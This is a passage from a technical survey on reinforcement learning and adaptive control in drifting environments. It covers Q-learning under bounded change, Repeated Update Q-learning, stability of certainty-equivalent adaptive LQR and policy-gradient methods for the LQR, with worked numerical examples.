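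The best step size depends on the noise and the drift, and an operator may know neither. Khodadadian runs copies of the tracker with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and averages their estimates, giving more weight to copies that have been accurate. Over a million steps this takes 21 copies. The total squared error is at most that of the best copy plus 8B²·log 21, or about 24B², where B is the radius of a known region that contains every target. The number of copies depends on the number of steps, T, so this version does need an end date. At each step it also needs one extra observation whose expected value is exactly the current target.

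### Evaluating a policy with a simulator

Khodadadian applies these results to estimating the value of a given policy, not to finding a good one. In each round, the learner calls a simulator of the current environment once from every state. The environment stays fixed during the round and may change before the next. An ordinary learner in a plant gets only one transition at a time, from the plant's current state.

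He also assumes that all the transition matrices share one stationary distribution, so drift can change the order in which the system visits its states, but not how often it visits each one in the long run. Padakandla's road junction violates this assumption, because heavier traffic makes long queues more frequent.

The example's unit noise variance is also optimistic for this application. With rewards between −1 and 1 and α = 0.9, values can reach a magnitude of 10, and Khodadadian's general upper bound on the noise variance is at least 162. With a variance of 162, the step size falls to 0.005 and the bound on the mean squared error rises to 12.8, which is a typical error of 3.6. The actual variance is smaller when the possible next states have similar values.

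The simulator can supply the extra observations for choosing a step size. From each state, it follows the policy for ℓ steps, where ℓ is random and has probability (1−α)α^ℓ. The learner records the reward at the end and divides it by 1−α, which gives the state's value on average. At α = 0.9 this takes ten times as many simulator calls as a TD update. Khodadadian notes that a learner could smooth these observations and skip TD, and does not show that combining the TD trackers needs fewer samples.

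### Q-learning near a fixed environment

To find a policy without a model, a learner can estimate Q*(x, u), the cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning does this by replacing Q(x, u), after a cost g and a move to state y, with

(1−η)·Q(x, u) + η·[g + α·min over b of Q(y, b)].

The minimum makes this update nonlinear, so Khodadadian's argument no longer applies. It also turns noise into bias. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, independently of the other. The smaller estimate is 4.5 on average, not 5. This bias persists under a constant step size because the noise never dies out.

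The convergence results for Q-learning in changing environments mostly take another route and limit how far the environment may stray. In an ε-MDP, the transition probabilities may differ at every step, but they always stay within a distance ε of those of one fixed base process. Szita and colleagues prove in the section *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* that the estimates end up within

2αMε/(1−α)

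of Q* for the base process, where M is the difference between the largest and smallest values of Q*. Their proof runs two learners side by side, one in the changing environment and one in the base process. The two systems move to the same next state with probability at least 1−ε. When they do not, the error in the observation is at most αM, so it averages at most αMε. The factor 2/(1−α) arises because later estimates build on earlier ones.

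A large disturbance can still produce a small ε. Szita and colleagues illustrate this with a two-segment pendulum, where a separate controller handles sudden changes in the dynamics and the learner only chooses which event to aim for next. The learner then faces an ε-MDP.

In the (ε,δ)-MDPs of Csáji and Monostori, costs may also vary, by up to δ. The limits apply only in the long run, so a finite number of larger deviations is allowed. One motivation is a factory where workers' fatigue or material quality affects how long jobs take but is not included in the model.

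Their guarantee uses a weaker notion than convergence. A sequence κ-approximates a target if, with probability one, it eventually stays within any distance slightly larger than κ of that target. This κ is a radius and has nothing to do with the contraction margin, so the radius is written r below. The relaxed convergence theorem covers any update of the form

V_{t+1}(x) = (1−η_t(x))·V_t(x) + η_t(x)·[(K_t V_t)(x) + noise]

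under three assumptions:

- The noise has mean zero given the past, and its variance is bounded.
- The step sizes for each state add up to infinity, and their squares have a finite sum.
- Each K_t is a contraction whose factor stays below some β < 1 in the long run.

If the fixed points of the K_t eventually stay within a distance d of some function V*, the estimates approach V* to within r = 4d/(1−β). For Q-learning, β = α, and the sensitivity bounds on the optimal value give d = αGε/(1−α)² + δ/(1−α). Here G is the largest cost of the base process, and ε bounds the sum of the absolute changes in the transition probabilities. The same theorem covers TD and a version of value iteration that updates one state at a time.

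This generality makes r much larger. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.9, and the environment shifts a probability of up to 0.005 from one next state to another. Csáji and Monostori's formula then gives r = 36, although no value exceeds 10. To bring that r down to 1, the shifts would have to stay below about 0.00014. The argument of Szita and colleagues gives 0.9 for the original shift of 0.005.

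Csáji and Monostori also show why the theorem needs small steps even without noise. They alternate between two contractions with fixed points at 1 and −1 and contraction factors of 0.9. Applying the maps in full from a start at 0 gives 1.9, −3.61 and 5.15, all outside the range between the fixed points, and the swings grow towards 19 in each direction. This happens because each map moves the estimate past its own fixed point, and the next map starts from further away. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate settles into swings of about 0.1 in each direction.

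### Experiments with varying environments

Csáji and Monostori's scheduler used Q-learning to shorten the time until the last job finished, and it did better when it kept its old values than when it restarted. Each run had only one disruption, at time 100: a resource broke down, a new resource became available, a new job arrived, or a customer cancelled a job. The results are averages over 100 random runs. This is a mild test, because the learner has a stable period after the disruption in which to recover.

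Their grid worlds changed at every step. A move cost 5 and hitting a mine cost 100, and the agent made a random move 5% of the time to explore. The table gives the average cost of an episode for different limits on the fluctuations in costs (rows) and on the probability that the agent moves in a random direction (columns).

| fluctuation in costs, up to | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
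| 0 | −55.5 | −41.4 | −16.7 | 46.0 |
| 50 | −42.7 | −34.5 | −10.1 | 52.1 |
| 100 | −6.8 | −14.5 | 6.6 | 68.7 |

Performance declines gradually, but in the last row a small amount of random movement helps, perhaps because it makes the agent explore more. These averages don't measure how close the learner came to the best policy for each setting, since random movement also raises the lowest achievable cost.

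### What bounded change leaves out

All these guarantees concern the distance from the optimum of the base process, not the optimum of the current process. Shrinking step sizes do no harm here because the target fluctuates around a fixed point, which an average over a long record estimates well.

A machine that wears out drifts in one direction rather than fluctuating around a fixed point. Suppose that its probability of failure at each step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over some years. The best base process has a probability of 0.3, and the environment is up to 0.2 away from it. With α = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, the bound of Szita and colleagues is then 36 and that of Csáji and Monostori is 1,440. Both bounds are useless because the values themselves cannot exceed 10. If a cost rises without limit, no base process exists. Csáji and Monostori listed slow, unbounded drift and guarantees for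 finite times as open problems.

Part of the argument for a constant step size carries over to control. Suppose that a learner updates every action in every state at each time step, without noise, and that Q* moves by at most D per time step. The Bellman operator is still a contraction, so the learner's values eventually lag Q* by at most D/(η(1−α)), as in the one-dimensional case. For D = 0.001, η = 0.027 and α = 0.9, this is 0.37. However, the general bound on the loss from acting on wrong values is 18 times larger, or 6.6, which is a weak guarantee for the policy when values are at most 10.

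Recent work covers other special kinds of change. Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2025), in *Reinforcement learning in convergently non-stationary environments*, prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges if the environment converges, as it does, for example, when one learner works under another that is still settling on a policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* studies environments that switch according to a Markov chain and derives the value of a fixed policy from that chain's statistics. Walton's bound applies to Q-learning along a single run and holds at finite times, but only when the changes slow down. None of these results covers a constant step size, a single run and steady drift together, and Khodadadian leaves for future work the extension from a simulator to a single run in a changing environment. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary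 Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids old data by partly or selectively restarting the learner, and measures success by dynamic regret.

### Actions the learner rarely tries

In practice, a learner updates only the estimated value of the action it takes. An action that looked bad a year ago may now be the best, but its estimate hardly changes because the learner rarely chooses it. With a step size of 0.01, halving an error takes 69 updates. If the learner chooses the action 1% of the time, this takes about 6,900 steps.

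Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, call this dependence policy bias. Their algorithm, Repeated Update Q-learning, repeats an update 1/π times when the learner chose the action with probability π. In practice it makes a single update with the larger step size

1 − (1−η)^(1/π).

For η = 0.01, the effective step size is 0.096 at π = 0.1 and 0.63 at π = 0.01. An earlier method, Frequency Adjusted Q-learning, divides the step size by π, but needs a cap to keep the result from growing without limit. Because of this cap, the method behaves like ordinary Q-learning below a certain probability.

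Larger steps reduce lag but make the estimates noisier. When a learner averages direct observations with step size η, the variance of its estimate is η/(2−η) times that of a single observation. This fraction is 0.5% for a step size of 0.01 and 46% for 0.63. An unlikely action that happens to yield a high reward once can therefore look attractive for a while.

Abdallah and Kaisers prove that their method converges in a fixed environment if the step sizes shrink fast enough relative to the probability of exploring. For changing environments, they report experiments. In the simplest one, a learner chose between two actions with average payoffs of 0 and 1, which swapped every 500 steps. With probability 0.01, the better action paid about −100 and the worse one 100. The average payoffs over 2,000 steps were as follows.

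| step size | Q-learning | Repeated Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Choosing at random would earn 0.5. The smallest step size made learning too slow to keep up with the swaps, and with a step size of 0.1, a single misleading payoff could distort the estimates. In the same game without swaps, the best results were 0.98 for Q-learning and 0.97 for Repeated Update. With swaps every 250 steps, they fell to 0.55 and 0.62.

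They also tested problems with several states: a corridor of ten cells, a taxi that carries passengers between four stations, and a grid with mines. The goal or the stations moved at regular intervals. The comparison included Dyna-Q, which stores past experience and replays random parts of it after each step. The table shows average payoffs for the fastest changes they tried, which came every 5,000 steps in the corridor, every 300,000 for the taxi and every 250,000 in the grid. The noise was large penalties that occurred with a probability of 0.1 in the corridor and 0.01 in the other two.

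| problem | noise | Q-learning | Repeated Update | Dyna-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | no | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| corridor | yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| taxi | no | 0.64 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| taxi | yes | −1.46 | −0.70 | −0.79 |
| mines | no | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| mines | yes | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Dyna-Q did best in all three problems without noise, and Repeated Update did best in all three with noise. Abdallah and Kaisers explain that replaying experience, as Dyna-Q does, effectively raises the step size for every action, which speeds up learning but also magnifies the effect of a misleading payoff. Repeated Update raises it only for unlikely actions. Each figure in this last table is a method's best result over a range of step sizes and exploration settings, so an operator who must choose these settings before seeing how fast the environment changes may do worse.

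## Re-estimating a linear system and recomputing its controller at every step

A controller for a linear system can estimate the matrices A and B from its observations and solve the Riccati equation for the gain. If it repeats this at every step, the gain follows the drift. But the closed loop (the system together with its controller) then also changes at every step, which can make it unstable even if each gain suits the system at that step.

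### Unstable motion from stable loops

With the input u = −Kx and no noise, the closed loop is x(t+1) = M·x(t), where M = A − BK. If M is constant, the state dies out when every eigenvalue of M is less than 1 in absolute value. Consider two such matrices for a state with two components:

M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]],  M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

All eigenvalues of M₁ and M₂ are zero, and applying either matrix twice turns any state into zero. But when the two alternate, starting from the state (0, 1), M₁ gives (2, 0), M₂ gives (0, 4), M₁ gives (8, 0) and M₂ gives (0, 16). The second component grows fourfold every two steps.

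Each matrix doubles one component and moves it to the other position, replacing what was there. Applying the same matrix again erases the doubled component, but applying the other matrix doubles it again and moves it back. This growth cannot occur in the scalar example because its state has only one component, which shrinks under any sequence of factors between −0.9 and 0.9.

*Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) explains the continuous-time version using eigenvectors, the directions along which a matrix only stretches or shrinks a state. If these directions turn quickly, the state can grow even though the matrix shrinks it along each of them. The loop stays stable if the matrix changes slowly enough, and in the example, holding each matrix for two steps is slow enough.

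### How slowly the loop must change

Kreisselmeier made this precise for adaptive control in *Adaptive control of a class of slowly time-varying plants* (1986). Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, restates the central lemma. Write ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which M can stretch a state, and suppose that every momentary matrix satisfies

‖M(t)^i‖ ≤ C·ρ^i for i = 0, 1, 2, …

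with ρ < 1. The constant C, at least 1, limits how far the state can grow before it decays. Suppose also that between any two times τ and t, the changes in M add up to at most c₀ + s·(t−τ). The state then dies out exponentially if some whole number N satisfies

s < (C^(−1/N) − ρ)/(N·C).

We can see why by dividing time into windows of N steps and treating M as fixed within each window at its starting value. Under even drift, this fixed value is wrong by at most N·s. If we treat the error as a disturbance, the state changes over one window by a factor of at most C·(ρ + C·N·s)^N, and the condition on s is exactly the requirement that this bound be below 1. A longer window gives the initial growth more time to decay, but it also lets M move further from its starting value. The allowance c₀ covers jumps, which may make the state grow for a while as long as it shrinks enough in the quieter windows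 to offset that growth.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. M₁ and M₂ satisfy the first requirement with C = 5 and ρ = 0.4. With N = 4, s can then be as large as 0.0134. The two matrices differ by 2, so the lemma permits a switch every 150 steps.

The lemma does not require the changes to stop. Kreisselmeier's paper therefore assumes only that the parameters vary slowly on average and stay in a known convex set in which every system can be stabilised. How fast they may vary depends on the stability margin of the controller designed for fixed parameters.

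In an adaptive loop, M depends on the estimates, so the estimates must not change too fast either. Miller uses an estimator that changes them at each step by at most the prediction error divided by the size of the recent signals. For a fixed system without noise, the squares of these ratios have a finite sum, so the total change over T steps grows at most in proportion to √T. The average change per step therefore shrinks to zero, and the loop is stable even if the estimates never reach the true values.

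Miller then lets the system's parameters drift, provided that their total change between any two times τ and t is at most c₀ + ε·(t−τ). This allows both occasional jumps and endless slow drift. If ε is small enough, the effects of the initial state and of every past disturbance still decay exponentially, and the bound has no separate term for drift. However, his controller places the closed-loop eigenvalues at chosen values and does not minimise a cost.

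Shahab and Miller (2019), in *A Convolution Bound Implies Tolerance to Time-variations and Unmodelled Dynamics*, extend the argument to many other controllers, including nonlinear ones. They group the windows and show that only a limited number in each group can contain a large parameter change. Suppose that disturbances fade by half at every step when the parameters are fixed, with an initial amplification of 2, that the designer accepts a slower fading factor of 0.9 under drift, and that the parameter vector has length at most 2. With c₀ = 0.2, their formula then requires windows of 44 steps and gives a permitted drift speed ε of about 0.0001 per step. In the scalar example, a drift of 0.001 per step is about ten times as fast.

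### One pass through the loop

A certainty-equivalent controller repeats the same five operations. In the scalar example, suppose the true *a* is 1.2, the estimate â is 1, and the state is 1. The controller applies the gain for â, so u = −0.618.

1. It predicts the next state from its estimate: 1 − 0.618 = 0.382.
2. It measures the actual next state, which is 0.582 without noise.
3. It corrects the estimate. The prediction error is 0.2, and the simplest rule, least mean squares (LMS), adds η times the old state times this error to â. With a step size η of 0.5, the new estimate is 1.1.
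4. It solves the Riccati equation for *a* = 1.1 and obtains a gain of 0.703.
5. It applies the input −0.703 × 0.582 = −0.409.

On the next pass the estimate rises only to 1.117, because each LMS correction multiplies the error in â by 1 − ηx² and the state is now smaller. The weight of the newest observation is therefore ηx² rather than η. At x = 0.1 a correction removes only 0.5% of the error, while at x = 2 it moves the estimate from 1 to 1.4, as far above the true value as it was below. At x = 3 each correction would make the error 3.5 times as large. The step size must therefore be small enough for the largest state the system will reach, and learning slows when the controller keeps the state small.

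Noise keeps the state moving, which gives the estimator data to learn from. With a noise variance of 1 and *a* near 1, the optimal gain holds the average of x² at 1.17. If *a* rises by 0.001 per step and the estimator uses step size η, the estimate lags by roughly 0.001/(1.17η), and noise adds roughly η/2 to its variance. The best step size is then about 0.014, and the typical error in â is about 0.1. The formula for the cost of a wrong gain gives an excess cost of about 1.4% for this error, which stays about the same as long as *a* is near 1. With a fixed gain, the cost was already 7% above the optimum after 200 steps of the same drift.

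### Least squares and forgetting

Recursive least squares replaces the constant step size with one that the data determine. In the scalar case, it keeps a running total h of all past values of x² and adds x times the prediction error, divided by h, to the estimate. Fisher and Annaswamy write out the case with several parameters, where a matrix replaces h. The estimator then takes larger steps in directions about which it has little data, whereas LMS uses the same η in every direction. This is an advantage when the parameters are fixed, but h keeps growing and the steps shrink, so the estimator eventually fails to track parameters that drift.

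Exponential forgetting multiplies h by a factor slightly below 1 before each addition. With a factor of 0.95 and an average x² of 1.17, h settles at about 23, and an observation with x = 1 has a weight of about 4%. This becomes a problem when the state stays near zero, because h falls to 0.14 after 100 steps. If a disturbance then pushes the state to 1, that observation gets a weight of 88%, and most of any noise in it goes into the estimate.

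One remedy is to discount old data selectively. Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues (2026), in *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control*, use directional forgetting to do this for a class of nonlinear systems. They prove that the errors eventually stay within a bound if the data vary enough within a certain subspace. *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation* (2026) instead changes the model of how the parameters move. The usual model is a random walk, whose variance grows without limit, so the designer's knowledge of plausible parameters eventually stops mattering. The paper's model shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at each step before adding the random change. This keeps the variance constant, so the designer's knowledge, for instance that the system is stable, has the same influence throughout.

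In *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2026) choose LMS because a forgetting factor has to match the speed of the drift, which makes good behaviour hard to guarantee. LMS doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because their theorem sets only an upper limit on η. A much smaller η also satisfies that limit but follows the drift more slowly.

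### A stability proof for LMS and LQR

In the model of Bartos and colleagues, A and B depend on a vector θ of unknown parameters that may change at every step. The controller measures the full state, and the theorem assumes the following:

- Disturbances never exceed some fixed size, but may otherwise follow any pattern.
- The entries of A and B are known functions of θ, each a constant plus multiples of the parameters.
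- θ always lies in a known convex, bounded set Θ, and for every value in Θ some gain stabilises the system.
- The diameter d of Θ, the largest distance between two of its points, is small enough, and so is the step size η.

The controller needs no stabilising gain to start with, since it can compute its first gain from any guess in Θ. After each correction, it moves the estimate θ̂ to the nearest point of Θ. If Θ is a range for each parameter, this means clipping each parameter's estimate to its range.

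The proof combines two quantities. One is the squared estimation error ‖θ̃‖², where θ̃ = θ̂ − θ. Let e be the part of the prediction error that comes from wrong parameters, w the disturbance, and Δθ the change in the parameters. If η is small enough for the largest states and inputs, then in one step

change in ‖θ̃‖² ≤ −η‖e‖² + η‖w‖² + 2d·‖Δθ‖.

Re-estimating after a wrong prediction reduces the estimation error, while disturbances and drift can increase it. Drift changes the squared distance between the parameters and the estimate by at most 2d·‖Δθ‖, because the old and new parameters are both within d of the estimate.

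The other quantity is xᵀP(θ̂)x, the cost-to-go that the controller would expect if its current estimates were exact and permanent. For suitable positive constants m, β and γ,

change in xᵀP(θ̂)x ≤ −m‖x‖² + β‖e‖² + γ‖w‖².

By itself this doesn't prove stability, because a large e can make the expected cost rise. But the same error also improves the estimate. Multiplying the first inequality by β/η and adding it to the second cancels the terms in e. The combined quantity xᵀP(θ̂)x + (β/η)‖θ̃‖² therefore changes by at most

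−m‖x‖² + (β+γ)‖w‖² + (2dβ/η)·‖Δθ‖.

A quantity of this kind, which falls whenever the state is large enough, is called a Lyapunov function. Adding up its changes over T steps gives the main bound:

Σ‖x‖² ≤ c₁‖x(0)‖² + c₂‖θ̃(0)‖² + c₃·Σ‖w‖² + c₄·Σ‖Δθ‖.

The argument is circular so far because it must prove that the state is bounded, but a suitable η exists only if it is. Bartos and colleagues assume a limit X on the size of the state, choose η in proportion to 1/X², and show that the Lyapunov function can't rise enough for the state to exceed X. A smaller η gives the estimation error more weight in that function, so the error can contribute up to an amount proportional to d²X². A consistent X therefore exists only if d is small.

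If the disturbances die out and the total parameter change is finite, the sum of squared states stays finite and the state goes to zero. If the drift never stops, the last term of the bound grows forever. But with a parameter change of v per step and disturbances of size at most W, the bound on the average squared state settles at c₃W² + c₄v. The drift can't continue in one direction forever, because θ has to stay in Θ.

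The bound on the size of the state is stronger in one respect, because it holds for every sequence of parameters in Θ, even one that jumps at every step. This is possible because the condition on d is strict. Bartos and colleagues give no explicit formula for it, but their proof requires (β/η)·d² to be less than half of m·X². Since ‖e‖² is at most d²/η for states up to size X, and e grows in proportion to the state, β‖e‖² is always less than half of m‖x‖². The expected cost then falls, apart from disturbances, even if the estimate never changes. So if Θ is that small, a fixed gain computed from any guess in Θ would also keep the state bounded, and the sum of squared states has a bound with no drift term. The theorem shows that re-estimating at every step does not destabilise such a system, but not that it can stabilise a system that a fixed gain would leave unstable.

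The term c₂‖θ̃(0)‖² stays the same however close to zero the state starts, because LMS hardly learns from small signals. In Miller's example with a similar estimator, the system's output doubles at every step without control, and it still grows by half at every step under the first gain, which is computed from wrong estimates. An output that starts at one millionth grows almost a thousandfold in 17 steps before the estimates change noticeably. Miller's own estimator divides each correction by the squared size of the signals, so it learns equally fast at any scale. To limit the effect of noise, it can skip observations whose prediction error is larger than wrong parameter estimates could cause.

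### Simulations of a quadrotor in wind

Bartos and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor has six state variables, is unstable without control and is nonlinear. The controller treats the nonlinear part as a disturbance. It has to estimate the horizontal wind force, which may lie between −10 and 10, and the inverse of the moment of inertia, which may lie between 50 and 500. The true inverse inertia was 250 throughout, and the first estimates were 0 for the wind and 100 for the inverse inertia. The step size was 50, which can work because the parameters affect the next state only through small coefficients. For the wind, the step-size condition holds at pitch angles of up to 1.41 radians.

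In one case the wind gradually died down, and the quadrotor settled at its target position. In the other, the wind followed a square wave of constant strength, and the controller kept the quadrotor from diverging. The quadrotor diverged when the initial gain was never updated.

This failure suggests adaptation can help well beyond the cases the theorem covers. Either the set of possible parameters was too large for the proof, or the nonlinear terms overwhelmed the fixed gain. But these runs compare the method only with a controller that does not adapt, so they don't show how LMS compares to least squares with forgetting, or how far its cost is from the optimum.

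*Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) extends the combination of LMS and certainty equivalence to nonlinear systems. It uses model predictive control, which plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The guarantee includes robustness to parameter changes. The system converges to the best feasible operating point if unknown model parameters are the only source of error. The analysis requires a system that is stable without control, which rules out the quadrotor.

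### Persistent excitation and the optimal gain

The stability results of Miller and of Bartos and colleagues don't require persistent excitation, meaning inputs and states varied enough to identify the parameters. This is useful because a controller that is working well produces little variety. But without that variety, the parameter estimates can settle on wrong values.

Suppose a scalar system follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, where *a* and *b* are unknown and both equal 1, and the current estimates are 1.356 for *a* and 1.5 for *b*. The optimal gain for these estimates is 0.711, so the controller predicts that a fraction 1.356 − 1.5 × 0.711 = 0.289 of the deviation will remain after one step. The true fraction is 1 − 0.711, which is also 0.289. Because the predictions are right on average, the prediction errors don't push the estimates towards the true values. The gain stays 15%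 too high, and the cost stays about 1.5% above the optimum.

As long as the input is always −0.711 times the state, the estimator cannot separate the effect of *a* from that of *b*, so the error stays hidden. Adding independent noise to the input separates them, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average cost by (1+p) × 0.01, or about 1.6%, slightly more than the loss it would remove. If the parameters are fixed, the designer can reduce the noise over time. If they drift, the noise has to continue because estimates that were once accurate may no longer be.

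Bartos and colleagues show the same effect on a linearised version of the quadrotor. When they added random noise to the inputs, the estimates approached the true inertia and followed the changing wind. They expect persistent excitation to make the policy asymptotically optimal, but they haven't proved this. Without persistent excitation, their method isn't guaranteed to reach the optimal gain.

The theory is more developed for fixed parameters. Fisher and Annaswamy first stabilise the system without an added signal, then add a sum of sine waves to learn the parameters. They point out that safety or actuator limits may restrict such exploration, so stability shouldn't depend on it. *Adaptive linear quadratic optimal control for discrete-time stochastic systems* (2026) proves that a suitably designed controller can reach the optimal cost without identifying every parameter. Other methods for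 fixed systems, including some that adjust the gain by gradient steps, update the policy at every step but need added noise and an initial stabilising gain.

### Choosing the model that moves least

*Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Yu, Gupta and Wierman, 2023) keeps the certainty-equivalent gain but replaces the estimator. After each step, its algorithm constructs the set of models that could have produced the observed transition with a disturbance no larger than a known limit W, picks one, and computes the LQR gain for it.

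The choice of model matters because the controller will apply the resulting gain to the next transition, for which it has no data yet. If the chosen model jumped around within the sets, the closed loop could change fast enough to become unstable, as in the example with M₁ and M₂. The algorithm therefore uses convex body chasing, a method for choosing a point from each of a series of convex sets while keeping the total distance moved small. The total distance the chosen models move is at most n times that of the best sequence in hindsight, plus a constant, where n is the number of parameters. The true parameters always lie in the sets, so the best sequence moves no farther than they do. If the true parameters move little, the chosen models therefore move little too, even if those models are far from the truth.

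The resulting bound on the state is

‖x(t)‖ ≤ W·c₁·Σ_s c₂^Δ(s,t)·ρ^(t−s),

where Δ(s,t) is the total parameter movement between times s and t, ρ is less than 1, and c₂ is greater than 1. If the parameters move by at most V over the whole run, the state never exceeds W·c₁·c₂^V/(1−ρ). Each additional unit of movement multiplies this limit by c₂. Yu and colleagues also cover total movement that grows without limit but ever more slowly.

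If the parameters drift steadily by v per step, the bound stays finite when c₂^v·ρ is less than 1. With c₂ = 100 and ρ = 0.9, this allows v up to about 0.023. In practice c₂ may be far larger, since it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Unlike the theorem of Bartos and colleagues, this one does not require Θ to be small, but it does require the drift to be slow or limited in total.

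The amount of computation grows with time. To choose a model, the algorithm samples random directions and solves an optimisation problem for each one. Every problem includes unknowns and constraints for each past step. For a system with two state variables and one input, which has up to six unknown parameters, each problem has about 70,000 unknowns after 10,000 steps. LMS stores only its current estimate and does the same amount of work at every step. Yu and colleagues suggest dropping or simplifying old data in practice, but their theorem does not cover this.

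Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with least squares on a simulated system that switches at random between two modes, staying in one for 5 steps on average and in the other for 10. The least-squares controllers used only the latest 5, 10 or 20 observations, with a forgetting factor of 0.95. In one run, the controller with the 20-step window failed to stabilise the system, and those with shorter windows stabilised it but with larger states than under the new algorithm. In another run, the controller with the 5-step window failed. The new algorithm stabilised the system both times and has no window to choose, but it does need the disturbance limit W. Two runs are little evidence, and they did not test LMS.

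Most other recent work on unknown time-varying linear systems bounds regret and assumes either that the system is stable without control or that a stabilising controller is available in advance.

### Classical adaptive control

Control engineers have studied drifting systems for decades, but usually not to minimise a cost. *Adaptive control of linear time-varying plants* (1987) shows that if the parameters vary slowly enough, suitable controller settings make the system behave almost like a fixed reference model. Chen and Astolfi, in *Adaptive Control for Systems with Time-Varying Parameters*, aim to regulate the system's output. A controller can meet such goals without minimising the cost. In the scalar example with *a* = 1, a gain of 1 cancels every deviation in a single step, the fastest possible, but its average cost is 24% above the optimum.

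Drift makes even these goals hard to meet exactly. Patil, Sun and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Parameter Systems with Asymptotic Tracking* with a scalar system in continuous time. Their Lyapunov function adds the squared state and the squared estimation error, much like that of Bartos and colleagues. If the parameter is constant, the update rule can cancel every term that might make this function grow. Drift adds a term that the controller cannot cancel, the product of the estimation error and the parameter's rate of change, because both factors are unknown. Bartos and colleagues keep the corresponding term in their bound, and the usual results in classical adaptive control likewise guarantee only that the error eventually stays within some limit.

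Patil and colleagues do better for systems without random noise. Their update rule responds to the sign of the tracking error, the difference between the state and a reference path, strongly enough to outweigh the largest possible effect of the drift. They prove that this error goes to zero even if the parameters never stop changing. The controller requires known bounds on the parameters and their first and second time derivatives, and any disturbance must be equally smooth. The parameter estimates need not converge to the true values, and the objective does not include control effort.

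## Moving the feedback gain by gradient steps

A controller that re-solves the Riccati equation at every step passes every error in its estimates on to the gain. Zhao, Chiuso and Dörfler (2025), in *Policy Gradient Adaptive Control for the LQR*, point out that the gain may then change a lot when the noise is large. The alternative is to start from the current gain and take a small step in the direction that lowers the long-run cost. Small steps also keep the closed loop from changing too fast, as the stability arguments for drifting systems require.

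### The cost as a function of the gain

For fixed A and B, let C(K) be the long-run average cost of the feedback u = −Kx. This cost is finite only if K stabilises the system. Write M = A − BK for the closed loop and W for the covariance of the noise. The cost-to-go of the gain is xᵀP_K x, apart from the effect of noise, and the state has a long-run covariance Σ_K, where

P_K = Q + KᵀRK + MᵀP_K M,  Σ_K = W + MΣ_K Mᵀ.

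Both equations are linear in their unknown matrix, so they are easier to solve than the Riccati equation. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, write the gradient in these terms. With the sign convention u = −Kx it is

∇C(K) = 2E_K Σ_K, where E_K = S_K K − BᵀP_K A and S_K = R + BᵀP_K B.

E_K is zero only at the optimal gain. In the scalar example, the gradient per unit of noise variance is 2[k − p_k(a−k)]/(1−(a−k)²), where p_k is the cost coefficient of the gain k. At a = 1.2 and k = 0.618, the gradient is −1.81, so raising the gain lowers the cost. The optimal gain is 0.794.

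A scalar gain stabilises the system if it lies between a−1 and a+1, and the cost rises to infinity at both ends. With several state variables, the set of stabilising gains need not be convex. The matrices M₁ and M₂ from the discussion of unstable motion each reduce any state to zero in two steps. If every state variable has its own input (so B is the identity), one gain produces M₁ and another M₂. The gain halfway between them produces the average, [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the two components at every step without reducing them.

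Without convexity, descent could in principle get stuck far from the optimum. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, ruled this out for a fixed system by proving that the cost is gradient dominated:

C(K) − C* ≤ c·‖∇C(K)‖²,

where C* is the optimal cost and c is a constant. A gain with zero gradient is therefore optimal. The gradient is also steep wherever the excess cost is large, so a small enough step always removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess. In the scalar example with *a* = 1.2, c is about 0.1.

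The right step size depends on the current gain, because the cost curve becomes very steep near the edge of the stabilising set. Two other kinds of step reduce this problem. The natural-gradient step leaves out Σ_K and moves to K − 2ηE_K. The Gauss–Newton step also divides by S_K and moves to K − 2ηS_K⁻¹E_K. With η = 1/2 it becomes Hewer's algorithm, which solves the Riccati equation by repeatedly computing the cost-to-go of the current gain and then the best gain for that cost-to-go. The table shows one step at *a* = 1.2 from two starting gains.

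| step | from k = 0.618 | from k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, η = 0.05 | 0.709 | 2.86 |
| natural gradient, η = 0.05 | 0.678 | 0.786 |
| Gauss–Newton, η = 0.05 | 0.637 | 0.372 |
| Gauss–Newton, η = 0.5 | 0.812 | 1.022 |

From 0.3, the plain gradient step jumps over the whole stabilising range, which ends at 2.2. The other steps stay inside it.

Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, found that even infinitely small steps along the plain gradient can lead to instability. The cost in this continuous-time problem is averaged over random initial states. If these states cover all directions, the gain converges to the optimum from any stabilising start. If they miss a direction, the cost may not reflect a loss of stability there, and for some systems the gain reaches the edge of the stabilising set in finite time. Weak excitation of the missing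 directions prevents this, but the smallest stability margin along the way is proportional to the square root of the excitation's strength, so excitation 100 times weaker leaves a tenth of the margin. A designer can avoid the problem by computing the gradient as if disturbances of equal size hit every state variable, which does not change the optimal gain.

### How far the gain lags behind

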